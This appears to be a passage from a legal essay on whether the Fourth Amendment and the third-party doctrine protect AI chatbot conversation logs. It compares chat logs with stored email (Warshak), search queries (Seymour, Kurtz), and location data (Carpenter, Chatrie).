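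Smith is more helpful to the user, because the Court's reasoning began with the pen register's inability to capture speech. Blackmun also accepted that Smith's conduct might have been "calculated to keep the contents of his conversation private." A prosecutor who relies on Smith to get the text of a chat would be applying a decision about dialed numbers to the content of a conversation. A prompt conveys the user's meaning, while a dialed number only tells the equipment where to send a call, though the two are sometimes compared because each system needs its input to work.

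Passing words through a company's machines also does not settle whether they are protected. As Stewart observed, the telephone network carried Katz's voice and could have recorded it, and he still had a reasonable expectation of privacy. The possibility that employees might listen did not end his protection either. Bank staff routinely handled Miller's checks, whereas OpenAI's staff may open conversations only for particular reasons, such as investigating abuse.

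The developer's role as recipient is harder for the user to get around. The telephone company in Katz carried a conversation between two people, but a chatbot user has no second person on the other end. Neither Miller nor Smith addressed whether a machine that answers counts as a confidant, who might have repeated the conversation to police. The telephone exchange in Smith did a human operator's work, but an operator only connected calls. In the user's favor, people return to their old conversations and use them like notes, and the majority in Chatrie treated emails and documents on Google's servers as something users reasonably regard as their own.

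The argument that users voluntarily share what they type is much weaker since Chatrie, in which the Court refused to find that people share information just by doing ordinary things on a phone. Privacy scholar Daniel Solove, writing on TeachPrivacy, calls the decision part of the third-party doctrine's "slow death." But the Court did not overrule Miller or Smith, and they still control records like the ones in those cases.

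### Which of a developer's records the doctrine reaches

A developer's files contain several kinds of data, and a court need not treat them all alike.

| What the developer holds | Closest comparison | Does the doctrine reach it? |
|---|---|---|
| Payment details and purchase history | Miller's bank records | Yes |
| Name and contact details | Information a customer gives a business to open an account | Yes |
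| Login times and IP addresses | The numbers Smith dialed | Yes, in ordinary amounts |
| GPS position | The location data in Chatrie | Probably not |
| Prompts and uploaded files | The words spoken in Katz's booth | Not plainly |
| The assistant's answers | A bank's statements, or the other half of a conversation | Not plainly |

Billing details fit the rule for bank records most easily. The developer is a party to the sale, just as the bank was a party to Miller's transactions, and the details show that someone bought a subscription but not how they used it. Login times and IP addresses resemble dialed numbers because the developer's equipment needs an address to send its answer to. A few of these records might show which account was active when a threat appeared online, but months of them could show roughly where someone had been from day to day, which would make it harder for the government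 to rely on Smith.

Protection is least certain for the assistant's answers. The developer's system wrote them, and Miller could not protect the monthly statements his banks had written about his account. But an answer usually reveals the question. If police could read ChatGPT's replies to a user who had asked about the symptoms of an overdose, they would not need to see the prompts. A court that protected prompts would therefore have to protect answers too for the protection to have much effect.

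Neither case, then, gives judges a rule they can simply apply to the conversation itself. The Sixth Circuit, a federal appeals court, faced a similar problem with stored email in United States v. Warshak (2010), where the government also argued that customers had given up their privacy by leaving their messages with a company.

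## Are prompts and answers protected in the way stored emails are?

The rule that protects stored email grew out of an older rule about letters. In *Ex parte Jackson* (1878), the Supreme Court upheld a federal law that banned lottery circulars from the mail, but said officials needed a warrant to open a sealed letter, just as they would to search the sender's papers at home. Justice Field wrote that the Fourth Amendment protects papers closed against inspection "wherever they may be." Officials could still examine a letter's "outward form and weight" and read newspapers and pamphlets, which senders leave open.

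The Court did not need any of this to decide the case, because the record did not show whether Jackson's envelope was sealed, but later courts have treated it as law. JSTOR Daily's *The Post Office and Privacy* describes Jackson as the first case in which the Court found that the Fourth Amendment protects private communications, and notes that the post office had from the beginning refused to open sealed letters without a warrant.

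A person who seals a letter keeps his privacy in it even though he has handed it to a stranger to carry. In 1878, however, the carrier was the government, and Chief Justice Taft later relied on that fact in Olmstead to deny telephone calls the same protection. Email raised the question again because a private company both carries and stores the messages.

### United States v. Warshak

Steven Warshak's Cincinnati company, Berkeley Premium Nutraceuticals, sold herbal supplements. Its best seller was Enzyte, advertised as increasing the size of a man's erection. By 2004 the company had 1,500 employees and annual sales of about $250 million. Much of the profit came from charging customers' credit cards for repeat shipments, often after signing them up without telling them. A jury convicted Warshak of fraud and money laundering. It also convicted his mother, Harriet, who had processed card payments.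 The Sixth Circuit heard their appeals together.

In *USA v. Harriet Warshak* (2010), Judge Boggs described how the government obtained about 27,000 of Steven Warshak's emails without a warrant. In October 2004, it asked his internet provider, NuVox, to keep copies of all his future emails and not to tell him. NuVox normally deleted emails from its server once Warshak had downloaded them, so the copies would not have existed without this request. The government collected the first batch with a subpoena in January 2005 and more that May with a court order, which required only reasonable grounds to think the emails were relevant to its investigation, a lower standard than probable cause. Warshak found out in May 2006, long after the government's permission to delay telling him had run out.

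Warshak argued that this violated the Fourth Amendment. Boggs reasoned that people use email to write to lovers, relatives and business partners, and that their accounts also hold receipts and appointments, so an agent who reads an account can "peer deeply" into its owner's activities. Katz had relied on the vital role of the public telephone, and by 2010 email had taken over much of that role from calls and letters. Boggs thought it would "defy common sense" to protect email less than those older forms. A provider like NuVox does the job of a post office or a telephone company, and police need a warrant to open a letter at the post office or to record a call secretly.

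The government pointed out that NuVox's contract let the company look at subscribers' emails for some purposes. Boggs answered that when the Supreme Court decided Katz, a telephone operator could listen to calls and a dishonest mail handler could tear open an envelope, yet callers and letter writers kept their privacy. He thought the same was true when a company had a legal right to look. In the 1960s telephone companies could lawfully monitor calls to protect themselves against illegal use of their lines, and NuVox had reserved a similar right to protect its service. Hotel guests have a reasonable expectation of privacy in their rooms even though maids come in to change the towels. But Boggs accepted that a provider might defeat the expectation of privacy by announcing that it would audit and monitor its subscribers' emails.

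He also had to explain why Miller did not control the case. He wrote that checks and deposit slips were simple business records, while emails could contain any kind of confidential communication. Miller's bank had also received his information to use in its own business, whereas NuVox was "an intermediary, not the intended recipient of the emails."

The Sixth Circuit therefore held that the government may not compel a commercial internet provider to hand over the contents of a subscriber's emails without a warrant based on probable cause. It also ruled that the Stored Communications Act is unconstitutional to the extent that it allows the government to obtain some stored emails with only a subpoena or court order.

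Warshak won this argument, but the court held that the emails were still admissible under the good-faith exception. The agents had relied on a statute that, as far as the court knew, nobody had successfully challenged under the Fourth Amendment since Congress passed it in 1986. The emails had not mattered much to the case, since prosecutors introduced only three of them at trial and got most of their evidence from a search of the company's headquarters under a warrant.

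Boggs could have decided the case on good faith alone, but he also addressed the constitutional question. He reasoned that if every court avoided it, officers could rely on a statute to conduct unconstitutional searches indefinitely. He warned that officers could no longer reasonably assume they may read private emails without a warrant.

### How far Warshak has spread

The decision binds only the federal courts of Kentucky, Michigan, Ohio and Tennessee, but its influence is much wider. According to a 2016 report by the House Judiciary Committee, the Justice Department began using warrants for email in all criminal cases soon after the ruling, and made this its policy in 2013. Also in 2016, the Ninth Circuit found that John Kitzhaber, a former governor of Oregon, had a protected interest in personal emails stored on the state's servers. In Carpenter v. United States (2018), Justice Kennedy's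 dissent cited Warshak as an example of when Miller and Smith may not apply.

The Supreme Court has never decided whether police need a warrant for stored email. This is probably partly because the Justice Department's policy is to get one, and a defendant whose emails were taken with a warrant has no reason to argue that the government needed one. The question may be going undecided for chat logs in the same way. In June 2026 a federal judge in Manhattan refused to cancel a warrant for the ChatGPT records of a man charged with securities fraud. Because the government already had a warrant, the judge did not need to decide whether one was required.

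### The case for treating a prompt like an email

In *ChatGPT, Claude, and the Fourth Amendment*, the lawyers Suarez and Mieczkowski (2026) argue that a prompt is exactly the kind of content Warshak protected, because the user composes it and entrusts it to a provider. They acknowledge that neither the Supreme Court nor the Eleventh Circuit has ruled on prompts. The Electronic Frontier Foundation (EFF), a digital-rights group that filed a brief supporting Warshak, treats the point as settled. It says people have the same reasonable expectation of privacy whether they draft an email, edit an online document or ask a chatbot a question. EFF is inferring this from the email cases, though the inference is strong.

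Much of Boggs's reasoning applies to AI chats. A chat log can reveal as much about a person's life as an inbox, and OpenAI's limited right to open conversations is similar to NuVox's right to protect its service. One difference favors the government. Boggs noted that NuVox's access was short-lived because messages left its server once Warshak had downloaded them, while OpenAI keeps an ordinary chat until the user deletes it. But most email users now leave years of messages on their provider's servers, and the Sixth Circuit's holding covers emails "stored with" a provider as well as those passing through.

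### The missing recipient

The harder problem is that the developer is the recipient of a prompt, not a carrier like NuVox or the telephone company in Katz. When someone asks Claude about a divorce, Anthropic's system uses the words to produce an answer, similar to how Miller's bank used a deposit slip to credit his account. So Boggs's second reason for distinguishing Miller does not apply to prompts. He did not say whether his other reason, that emails are confidential communications and not business records, would have been enough by itself.

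However, I don't expect a court to make protection depend entirely on whether there is a human recipient. If it did, police could read an unsent email draft without a warrant but would need one to read the same email once it was sent. Online documents and calendars often have no recipient either, yet the majority in Chatrie listed both alongside emails. The hotel comparison in Warshak also supports this view, since a guest's privacy in the room does not depend on sending anything from it.

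However, the developer's system reads a prompt for its meaning and responds to it, whereas a hotel does not reply to what a guest writes in a diary. No email or document case deals with a provider that takes part in the exchange. A judge who sees the chatbot as a tool will probably find the comparison to a draft email persuasive, but one who sees it as the other party to a conversation may not.

Warshak is more useful for the assistant's answers. The ruling covers emails that a subscriber receives as well as those he sends, so a user does not lose his privacy in a log merely because the assistant wrote half of it. The comparison is imperfect, though, because incoming emails usually come from outsiders, while the provider's own system produces the answers. In that respect the answers are like the bank statements in Miller, which the Fourth Amendment did not protect.

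Some services also involve companies other than the developer. The panelists in Perkins Coie's report warned that a court might find no reasonable expectation of privacy where a user relies on several layers of AI agents or on third-party plug-ins, because so many businesses could access the data. An email also passes through several companies' servers, so the number of companies alone should not decide the question. It would matter more if those companies used the conversation for their own purposes.

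### Search queries in Colorado

Search queries are the closest precedent, because they are also sent to a company's computers rather than to another person.

In August 2020 a fire at a house in Denver killed five people. A neighbor's camera had recorded three masked figures, but after two months and at least 23 search warrants the police had no suspects. They guessed that the arsonists had looked up the address beforehand, so they obtained a warrant requiring Google to list the accounts that had searched for it in the fifteen days before the fire. Google returned 61 searches by eight accounts, without names. Five of the accounts had IP addresses in Colorado. The police identified the users with a further warrant, and prosecutors charged Gavin Seymour and two others with murder.

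In *The People of the State of Colorado v. Gavin Seymour* (2023), Justice Hood wrote for four of the Colorado Supreme Court's seven justices. He applied the Katz test and found that Seymour had a reasonable expectation of privacy in his search history. Seymour had used a search engine that encrypts users' data and restricts its own employees' access to it, and he had done nothing to make his searches public. A search history could reveal someone's religion or illnesses as readily as a record of their movements could. It did not matter that the police first saw only IP addresses, since they could easily connect an address to a person.

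This part of the ruling rests entirely on the Colorado Constitution. Colorado rejected the third-party doctrine for bank records in 1980 and for telephone records in 1983, and Hood saw no reason to treat searches differently. He acknowledged that most federal courts would reject Seymour's claim under the Fourth Amendment. He may have overstated the federal case law against Seymour, because most of the decisions he cited concerned IP addresses and similar data, not the words people typed. Even so, Seymour does not establish that the federal Katz test protects searches, and a defendant in federal court could use it only as an example of how a judge might reason.

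The court did find a different federal right. The Fourth Amendment also restricts seizures, which occur when the government meaningfully interferes with someone's possession of property. Google's terms say that users own their content, so Hood concluded that copying Seymour's search history was a seizure, even though Seymour could still use it. This argument avoids the third-party doctrine because it depends on ownership, not privacy. Hood limited this conclusion to Google because other companies may have different terms. A ChatGPT user making the same argument would need to show that OpenAI's terms give users ownership of their conversations.

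Hood also held that searching Google for information is expressive activity. In 2002 the same court had protected customers' purchase records at the Tattered Cover bookstore because people buy books to explore ideas, and he thought they use the internet for much the same reason. Judges must therefore apply the warrant rules to search histories with "scrupulous exactitude," a U.S. Supreme Court standard. Hood doubted that a search term alone was expressive enough, and relied on the user visiting a page to learn something. A chat log records both steps, because a chatbot user reads the answer in the same place as the question.

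Suarez and Mieczkowski think this argument applies with more force to a prompt than to a keyword. They suggest that the First Amendment may offer as good a basis as the Fourth for challenging a demand for chats. A First Amendment argument would help a defendant attack a warrant, especially one that demands a user's entire history. It would be less useful for establishing that the police needed a warrant in the first place, since the "scrupulous exactitude" standard governs how strictly judges apply the search-and-seizure rules, not when those rules apply.

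Seymour did not benefit from this, because the court found the police had acted in good faith and refused to suppress the evidence.

### Search queries in Pennsylvania

Commonwealth v. Kurtz, the Pennsylvania case that prosecutors can cite, also began with a warrant to Google. In July 2016 a man abducted a woman from her home in a remote part of Northumberland County and raped her. The state police had no suspect, so they asked Google who had searched for her name or address in the week before. One of the IP addresses from Google led them to John Edward Kurtz. A jury convicted him of attacks on several victims, and he received a sentence of 59 to 280 years.

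The Pennsylvania Supreme Court upheld the result in December 2025, but Kerr's *Are There Fourth Amendment Rights in Google Search Terms?* (2025) points out that there was no majority opinion, so the court did not hold that searches are unprotected. Only three of the seven justices decided the privacy question. Their lead opinion, by Justice Wecht, found no protection under the federal or the state constitution. Chief Justice Todd, concurring in *Commonwealth of Pennsylvania v. John Edward Kurtz* (2025), thought the police had shown probable cause for their warrant, so she did not need to decide whether they had needed one. Two justices joined her. One of them, Justice Mundy (2025), wrote separately that she would agree with Wecht if she had to reach the question. Justice Donohue (2025) dissented.

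Three justices voted against privacy, a fourth leaned the same way, and one voted for it. The case shows how some judges think, but it does not set a binding rule on privacy in searches, even for Pennsylvania's lower courts.

As Donohue describes it, the lead opinion reasoned that people who use Google for convenience give it information voluntarily, because they could go to a library or telephone a restaurant instead. It compared the ordinary user to a person talking on his front porch, within earshot of the neighbors. It left room for a different result where someone had taken steps to hide their activity, for example by using a VPN, which masks the user's IP address.

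This reasoning would weaken chatbot users' claim to protection, because if Google is optional, ChatGPT must be too. The exception for careful users would seldom help them, since people usually sign in to ChatGPT with an account in their own name. The exception also does not fit the rest of the argument because, as Donohue pointed out, a person with a VPN still sends the search to Google. If voluntarily giving words to a company removes their protection, disguising the sender should not restore it.

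Donohue thought searches had become so ordinary that using Google was voluntary only in the sense that using a light switch instead of candles is. She also rejected the porch comparison. A search is a question to "a mechanistic algorithm," she wrote, and people tell it things they would not tell another person. She imagined a pregnant eighteen-year-old, not yet ready to speak to her parents, who types "teen pregnancy resources" into her phone. She could just as naturally ask a chatbot, and the lack of a human recipient would then favor her, because no confidant has heard the secret and is free to repeat it to the police.

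A federal judge would find this hard to adopt in full, because Smith treated the phone company's automatic equipment like a human operator. Donohue was free to disagree because Pennsylvania had already rejected Miller in 1979 and Smith in 1989 under its own constitution. To follow her, a federal judge would have to limit Smith to the kind of information it involved, dialed numbers. Warshak shows that this is a reasonable reading, but the judge would need to explain why automation matters for words if it did not matter for numbers.

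### What a conversation adds to a query

Police often have to guess why someone made a search. In the Seymour case, one of the five Colorado accounts belonged to a woman whom police ruled out because she was related to the victims. She had searched for the address of the house, as the suspects had, and the searches alone did not distinguish her from them. If they had all asked a chatbot instead, the logs might well have shown who wanted directions for a visit and who wanted to know when the family would be asleep.

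Suarez and Mieczkowski describe a person writing a prompt as "reasoning aloud" and disclosing motive, the order of events and a state of mind that a search box never captured. The assistant may ask for details, and the user may correct a misunderstanding or explain why the first answer did not help. The log keeps all of this, including the assistant's replies. A search for "how to escape an abusive relationship," one of EFF's examples, reveals a possible problem, but someone who discusses it with a chatbot for an hour may have described the partner, the children, the money and the plan for leaving.

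This makes the case for protecting chats stronger than the case for protecting searches. A court that protected searches could hardly refuse to protect chats on the ground that they reveal less. Even a court that refused to protect searches might protect chats, reasoning that a few keywords are closer to an instruction to a machine, while an extended conversation is closer to the correspondence in Warshak.

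The intimacy of the records did not help the customer in Miller, although Justice Brennan stressed it in his dissent. Warshak avoided that problem by comparing email with letters and telephone calls, which the Supreme Court already protected. The Court first gave real weight to how much a company's records reveal about the person they describe in Carpenter.

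## What did Carpenter and Chatrie change for data held by technology companies?

Investigators suspected Timothy Carpenter of a string of Radio Shack robberies and wanted to know where he had been when they happened. A mobile phone connects to nearby antennas, called cell sites, throughout the day, and the wireless carrier keeps a time-stamped record of each connection, partly to find weak spots in its network. Investigators got Carpenter's records from two carriers using court orders rather than warrants. One order covered seven days, and the carrier that received the other handed over 127 days of records. The government later argued that the records placed Carpenter at a robbery at the exact time it happened.

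In Carpenter v. United States (2018), the Supreme Court held 5–4 that getting these records was a search. Miller and Smith seemed to favor the government, because the carriers had collected the records for their own business. Chief Justice Roberts gave two reasons for not following those cases.

One reason was how much the records reveal. Miller and Smith had involved limited kinds of information, while cell-site records trace a person's movements day after day, including visits to homes, doctors' offices and political headquarters. Police had always been able to follow a suspect, but doing so for weeks was expensive and therefore rare. With cell-site records, they could easily retrace the past movements of anyone who carried a phone, even someone nobody had suspected at the time.

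The other reason was that cell-site records are "not truly 'shared'" in the normal sense. The official summary of the opinion, which FindLaw reproduces, explains that people need a phone to take part in modern life, and that the phone generates the records without its owner doing anything more than turning it on. This reasoning gives chatbot users little help, because typing a question into ChatGPT involves much more than switching on a phone. A prosecutor could accept everything in Carpenter and still argue that the Fourth Amendment does not protect chat logs.

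Roberts called the decision narrow. He left Miller and Smith in force and held only that getting seven days of records was a search, without deciding whether getting fewer days would also be one. He also left open whether "tower dumps," in which a carrier lists every phone that connected to a cell site, were legal. Just Security's *Fencing with Fourth Amendment* notes that Carpenter still lost later under the good-faith exception, as Warshak had before him.

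### How lower courts applied Carpenter

Roberts had listed several considerations without saying how to combine them, so judges had to work that out. *The Impact of Carpenter v. United States in the Lower Courts* (Tokson, 2021) examined all 857 federal and state judgments that had applied *Carpenter* by the end of March 2021. In 217 of them, the court decided whether police had carried out a search.

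Judges most often considered how much data the police had collected (116 decisions) and how revealing it was (93 decisions). Both factors correlated strongly with the outcome. In United States v. Trice, for example, police hid a camera near a suspect's apartment door and recorded four short clips over six hours. The Sixth Circuit held that this was not a search, partly because the camera captured much less than the tracking in Carpenter. Roberts had also stressed that phone tracking can reach everyone, but that factor had virtually no effect on outcomes, and several courts expressly refused to consider it.

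Sixty-one decisions considered whether the person had disclosed the data voluntarily, and in 82.6% of them this counted against the defendant. In 2021, a judge might have agreed that a chatbot user's conversations were revealing but still counted it against the user that they had chosen to type them. Tokson criticizes this approach because optional services such as dating apps often collect especially intimate information, and a service that most people can avoid may be a necessity for someone who is disabled or poor.

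Tokson found little resistance to Carpenter. Only 29 of the 217 decisions relied on the third-party doctrine so heavily that they arguably strayed from the ruling, and the proportion fell over time. But his full study, *The Aftermath of Carpenter*, published in the Harvard Law Review, describes some courts reading the decision broadly and others trying to narrow it.

The good-faith exception had a much larger effect. Of 399 decisions that substantively applied Carpenter to a Fourth Amendment search, 144 were resolved on good faith without deciding whether there had been a search. In most of those, police had collected phone location records without a warrant, as in Carpenter. This partly explains why the law develops slowly, since a judge who can admit evidence on good faith does not need to decide what the Constitution protects. A judge in an early chat log case could likewise admit the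 logs without deciding whether the Constitution protects them.

### The credit union in Midlothian

The Supreme Court did not return to the subject until Chatrie. On May 20, 2019, an armed man stole $195,000 from a credit union in Midlothian, Virginia, and left on foot. Witnesses and security footage showed that he had approached from the corner of a church next door, apparently talking on a phone, but the police learned nothing else about him.

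The police turned to Google, whose Location History service recorded a phone's position about every two minutes once the user switched it on, even when the phone was not in use. More than 500 million people had enabled it. The police obtained a geofence warrant, which requires a company to report which phones were inside a virtual boundary, in this case a circle with a radius of 150 meters around the credit union.

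According to the U.S. Supreme Court's opinion in *Chatrie v. United States* (2026), Google first gave the police location data, without names, for 19 users who had been inside the circle during the hour around the robbery. The police chose nine of them, and Google supplied those users' movements over two hours, including outside the circle. The police then chose three, and Google identified them. One was Okello Chatrie, who had entered the circle about ten minutes before the robbery and headed toward a residential area immediately after it.

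The trial court thought the warrant plainly unconstitutional but admitted the evidence because the police had relied on the warrant in good faith. A panel of the Fourth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Virginia and nearby states, held that no search had occurred, because Chatrie had voluntarily exposed two hours of data to Google. The full court then reheard the case and split seven to seven on whether there had been a search.

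On June 29, 2026, the Supreme Court ruled six to three that the police had conducted a search. Chief Justice Roberts and Justices Sotomayor, Kavanaugh and Jackson joined Justice Kagan's majority opinion, and Justice Gorsuch agreed with the result for a different reason. The Court sent the case back to the Fourth Circuit to decide whether the warrant was valid.

### More revealing than cell-site records

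Kagan applied the Katz test, beginning with Carpenter, and argued that everything Roberts had relied on in that case was at least as true of Location History. Cell-site records had placed Carpenter within an area of one-eighth to four square miles about 101 times a day. Location History placed Chatrie within about 20 meters up to 720 times a day, and could estimate which floor of a building a phone was on.

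A chat log differs in kind from location data because it records thoughts and questions more than movements, and it often supplies what location data leaves out. The government argued that one stop at a doctor's office does not show why the person went. If that person asks Claude about a diagnosis on the way home, the chat log shows the reason.

Kagan also relied on the fact that Location History lets police look back in time. As with cell-site records, police do not need to decide in advance whom to watch, and with Location History they do not even need a suspect. Whichever place turns out to matter, she wrote, Google had in effect been watching it all along. Chat logs also let police look back. According to Perkins Coie's report of a panel held before the ruling, the speakers noted that only the provider's retention policy limits how far back police can go in AI chats, and that police face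 few obstacles in getting the data.

The comparison is weaker in one respect, because a chatbot records only what someone chooses to tell it. Location History, once enabled, automatically recorded its users' movements, including trips to church or to a friend's house. Kagan's fear that the government would possess a "virtual panopticon," a prison in which guards can watch every inmate at any time, therefore applies less directly to a developer's files. It applies better to reverse prompt warrants, in which police ask a developer to find whoever typed a certain thing, because any user's conversation might match.

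### Records that the user regards as his own

Carriers kept cell-site records for their own purposes, and most customers did not know the records existed. People used Location History themselves, to remember a restaurant or check how far they had walked, and they could edit it. Kagan called it a personal journal and compared it with other private materials ("think of emails, documents, photographs, or calendars") that a user reasonably sees as his own even when they are stored on Google's servers.

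This part of the opinion helps chatbot users most. People reread and continue old conversations, and they can delete them, so a chat log resembles a journal at least as much as a list of coordinates does. TeachPrivacy treats this as a separate limit on the third-party doctrine. Daniel Solove reads the opinion to mean that the doctrine probably does not apply to data that people view as their own, even if a company holds it.

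The assistant's answers are harder to fit under these rulings because the developer's system wrote them. Kagan's description of Location History offers some support for protecting them. She noted that a user sees both the stored data and "the content Google creates from it," such as a timeline of past trips, traffic updates and recommendations. She did not treat Google's contribution as a reason to regard the whole record as Google's. But she was describing how the service works, and the police in Chatrie asked for locations, not recommendations. A prosecutor would argue that an answer from ChatGPT is much more the developer's own product than a map of where the user has been.

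### Two hours of data

The government mainly argued that two hours was too short to matter. Kagan answered that data from a short period can reveal a visit to a psychiatrist, a criminal defense lawyer or a political rally. Even in this case, the second batch of data showed people's trips to private homes, a school and a hospital.

She also rejected the idea that a search begins only when police have collected a certain amount of information. An officer who opens a front door a crack and sees only a rug has still searched the house, and in Katz the agents recorded only 18 minutes of conversation. What the police find doesn't matter either, since they cannot know that beforehand. She added that a short period helps police more than it limits them when they can choose any two hours from a complete database. A cutoff would also be hard to apply. If collecting six hours of data did not count as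 a search, it would be unclear whether an officer could take a morning's data, wait half an hour and ask for the afternoon's.

If the Fourth Amendment protects chat logs, a request for a single conversation is as much a search as a request for a year of them, even if the conversation turns out to be about recipes. However, this part of the opinion does not address whether chat logs are protected. Kagan wrote that "where the Fourth Amendment applies, it applies," and a prosecutor would dispute that it applies to chats.

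Tokson, who supports the ruling, thinks she went too far. In *Breaking Down Chatrie v. US, the Supreme Court's Landmark Fourth Amendment Decision*, on the blog Dorf on Law, he accepts that duration should not matter when police can look back through a complete record. But an officer can lawfully photograph a house from the sidewalk, while filming the same house for months with a hidden camera may not be lawful. He worries that if courts can never consider duration, they may have to treat the two alike and would then permit both.

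### Opting in

The government also argued that Chatrie, unlike Carpenter, had chosen to share his location data. Users had to switch on Location History, and only about a third of Google account holders had done so.

Kagan gave a narrow answer and a broad one. The narrow answer was that someone who clicked "yes" on Google's prompt had not knowingly shared a complete record of his movements. Google repeatedly prompted people to enable the service and warned Android users that their devices would not "work correctly" without it, but it did not tell them in the prompt how often or how precisely it would record them, or that it might give the results to the government. This reasoning does not help a chatbot user much, because a person who types a question to ChatGPT knows exactly what words he is sending, and to which service.

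The broad answer does help. Kagan refused to decide the question one app or one feature at a time, because almost everything people do on a smartphone requires some choice, including sending a message on Gmail, uploading a photo and adding a calendar entry. Each of these puts private material on a company's servers. She also declined to make the answer depend on how many people use a service. When the government suggested that the case would be much closer if 80% of account holders had enabled Location History, she asked what would happen if a popular service lost its following, or if only one age group used it. She concluded that phone users do not share private information with companies "just by doing the ordinary things cell-phone users do."

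Asking a chatbot a question on a phone is now one of those ordinary things. Under this reasoning, the user would not lose protection just because they could have gone without ChatGPT, as many people do. Kagan wrote only about phones, but many people also use chatbots on laptops, and it would be strange if the same conversation lost its protection there. Tokson expects the reasoning to cover much of what people do on the internet.

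A prosecutor could use one sentence in Chatrie against a chatbot user. Kagan wrote that people do not share Location History "in the normal sense of wanting a third party to see or use it." A chatbot user does want the developer's system to use the prompt, because it cannot answer otherwise. Read literally, the sentence would not cover chats. But a person who enabled Location History also wanted Google's computers to use the data, to provide traffic updates and maps of past trips, and the Court still protected him. The sentence makes more sense if "use" means use for something other than the service the user asked for. A judge's choice between these readings could well decide a case about prompts.

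### Gorsuch's property theory

Justice Gorsuch would have abandoned the Katz test. He asked how two hours of digital tracking could violate a reasonable expectation of privacy when an officer could lawfully follow Chatrie for just as long, and why Location History was not "truly shared" if bank records were. The first question would not apply to chatbot conversations, because police have never been able to learn what someone is typing by watching from the street.

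Gorsuch preferred to ask whether the police had searched one of the things that the Fourth Amendment lists. "Effects," he wrote, meant personal property when the Amendment was adopted, and Chatrie's Location History, a diary of his travels, was his property. In its agreement, Google called the data "your" information, promised to guard it against unauthorized access, and let Chatrie review, edit, export and delete it. Someone who can use a thing, destroy it and keep others away from it has most of the rights that make up ownership. Gorsuch also cited state laws that treat computer data as property, and the Colorado Supreme Court's ruling that copying Gavin Seymour's search history interfered with Seymour's possession of it.

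He did not think it mattered that Google held the data and could use it for some purposes, because a driver who gives his keys to a valet still owns the car. He concluded that the government had conducted a search because it made Google look through Chatrie's data on its behalf and then examined the results.

Gorsuch's property theory could protect a prompt even though the developer receives it. A user could let OpenAI read and answer his words and keep his rights in them, just as a driver who lets a valet park his car keeps his rights in the car. But the theory depends on what the user owns, and a developer could change that in its contract. Solove doubts that people have the property rights in data that Gorsuch assumes. Tokson, in *Chatrie and the Supreme Court's Embrace of Privacy Doctrine*, points out that Gorsuch won no other votes, even though Chatrie's lawyer had made property his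 lead argument and the facts suited it unusually well. For now, a defendant has good reason to add a property argument to a Katz argument, but little reason to rely on it alone.

### The dissents

Justice Alito objected first that the Court should not have decided the question. The police had a warrant, so Chatrie was almost certain to lose under the good-faith exception however the Court ruled. Google had also changed its system in July 2025 to keep Location History on users' devices, and it says it can no longer answer this kind of warrant. Justice Thomas joined only this part of the dissent.

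On the merits, Alito asked readers to imagine that Chatrie liked road trips and had signed a contract with a travel agency. The agency would suggest places to visit, and in return it could keep a detailed record of his trips and use it to develop its business. Alito argued that if a nineteenth-century grand jury had subpoenaed the record, Chatrie would have had no ground to object, because courts did not then consider an order to produce documents a search.

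The example closely matches someone planning a holiday with a chatbot, including the company's use of the record to improve its product. But Alito's historical reasoning would also mean that a subpoena to an internet provider for a customer's stored email is not a search. Carpenter had already rejected the view that orders to produce documents are never searches, and no other justice joined this part of Alito's dissent.

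Alito also argued that the police never saw Chatrie's files. Google consulted them and produced a spreadsheet of facts about where phones had been, and nobody owns historical facts. If Chatrie had written a memoir of his crimes, Alito wrote, the police could have asked the proofreader whether Chatrie was at the credit union that day. Even if this argument works for location data, it does not work for chat logs, because police who want a conversation normally want the text itself.

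His comparison of Google to Miller's bank, as a company in a business relationship with its customers, has more force today. He added that Miller's rule now looks arbitrary if it doesn't cover location data. Bank records can also show which churches and political groups a person supports and whether they have seen a psychiatrist, and it is hard to live without a debit card. The majority had no real answer to this. Just Security, which welcomes the decision, agrees that the Court has not fully explained why getting location records is a search when getting bank records is not. Solove also objects that telephones and bank accounts were already indispensable in the 1970s.

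Alito then asked whether the police would now need a warrant for someone's Amazon purchases, Venmo payments or Google search history. In his view these "fall squarely within the third-party doctrine," and nothing in the ruling on location data formally changed that. If he is right about searches, prompts could fall under the doctrine too, since both are words that a user sends to a company's computers to get an answer. His statement has little authority, though, because no other justice joined that section of his dissent and the majority did not discuss search history. Alito himself predicted that the limits on the ruling would soon fade and that the warrant requirement "might soon come for all forms of digital surveillance."

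In a one-paragraph dissent, Justice Barrett said she had "no quarrel" with Carpenter but thought it did not protect Chatrie, because his data showed movements in public and he had chosen to share it with Google. She also joined Alito's discussion of Miller. Her vote on chat logs is hard to predict because conversations are not public movements, but users disclose them at least as voluntarily as Chatrie disclosed his data.

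### The holding and the reasoning

Lower courts must follow the holding of a Supreme Court case, which is what the Court decided. The rest of the opinion guides them but does not bind them in the same way. In Chatrie, the Court held that police conduct a search when they access a phone user's location information, even for two hours and even when a technology company holds it, but the holding does not mention conversations.

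The comparison with emails and documents is not part of the holding. Kagan assumed that people reasonably expect privacy in their email to show that they should expect it in their location data too. Five justices signed this statement, which is strong evidence of how they would rule on email, and Gorsuch noted with approval that the majority was protective of it. A lower court would be unlikely to ignore this. But nobody had searched Chatrie's email, and the Court did not say that police always need a warrant for email.

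Even if the passage settled the law on email, it would not settle the law on chats. Kagan's examples are things that a person writes or collects and a company stores. A conversation with Claude consists partly of the company's own output, and the user sends his half to the company's system for a reply. A judge could accept the passage and still think that a chat is more like Miller's dealings with his bank. A judge who thinks people treat their chats as private notes could instead find that the passage already covers them.

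Commentators disagree about how much the ruling changed. Tokson describes the third-party doctrine as "on life support" and increasingly confined to a few old cases. Tech Policy Press' *Breaking Down the Implications of the Landmark Chatrie Ruling* treats the doctrine as finished for data held by cloud services, including messages, journals, health logs and web browsing. Just Security calls the decision "modest and incremental" and says it may affect only a limited range of information. The law firm Stevens & Lee, in *Chatrie and the Future of Digital Privacy*, considers it an open question whether and how the doctrine applies to digital information, despite the comparison with email.

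The narrow reading is the safer account of what courts must do now, because Kagan's opinion did not decide how to treat other kinds of data and did not overrule Miller or Smith. But the broad reading better explains her discussion of ordinary phone use. If she had wanted a rule for location data alone, she could have stopped after describing Google's misleading prompts. Since Google no longer holds the data police sought with this geofence warrant, the opinion will probably matter mostly for its reasoning.

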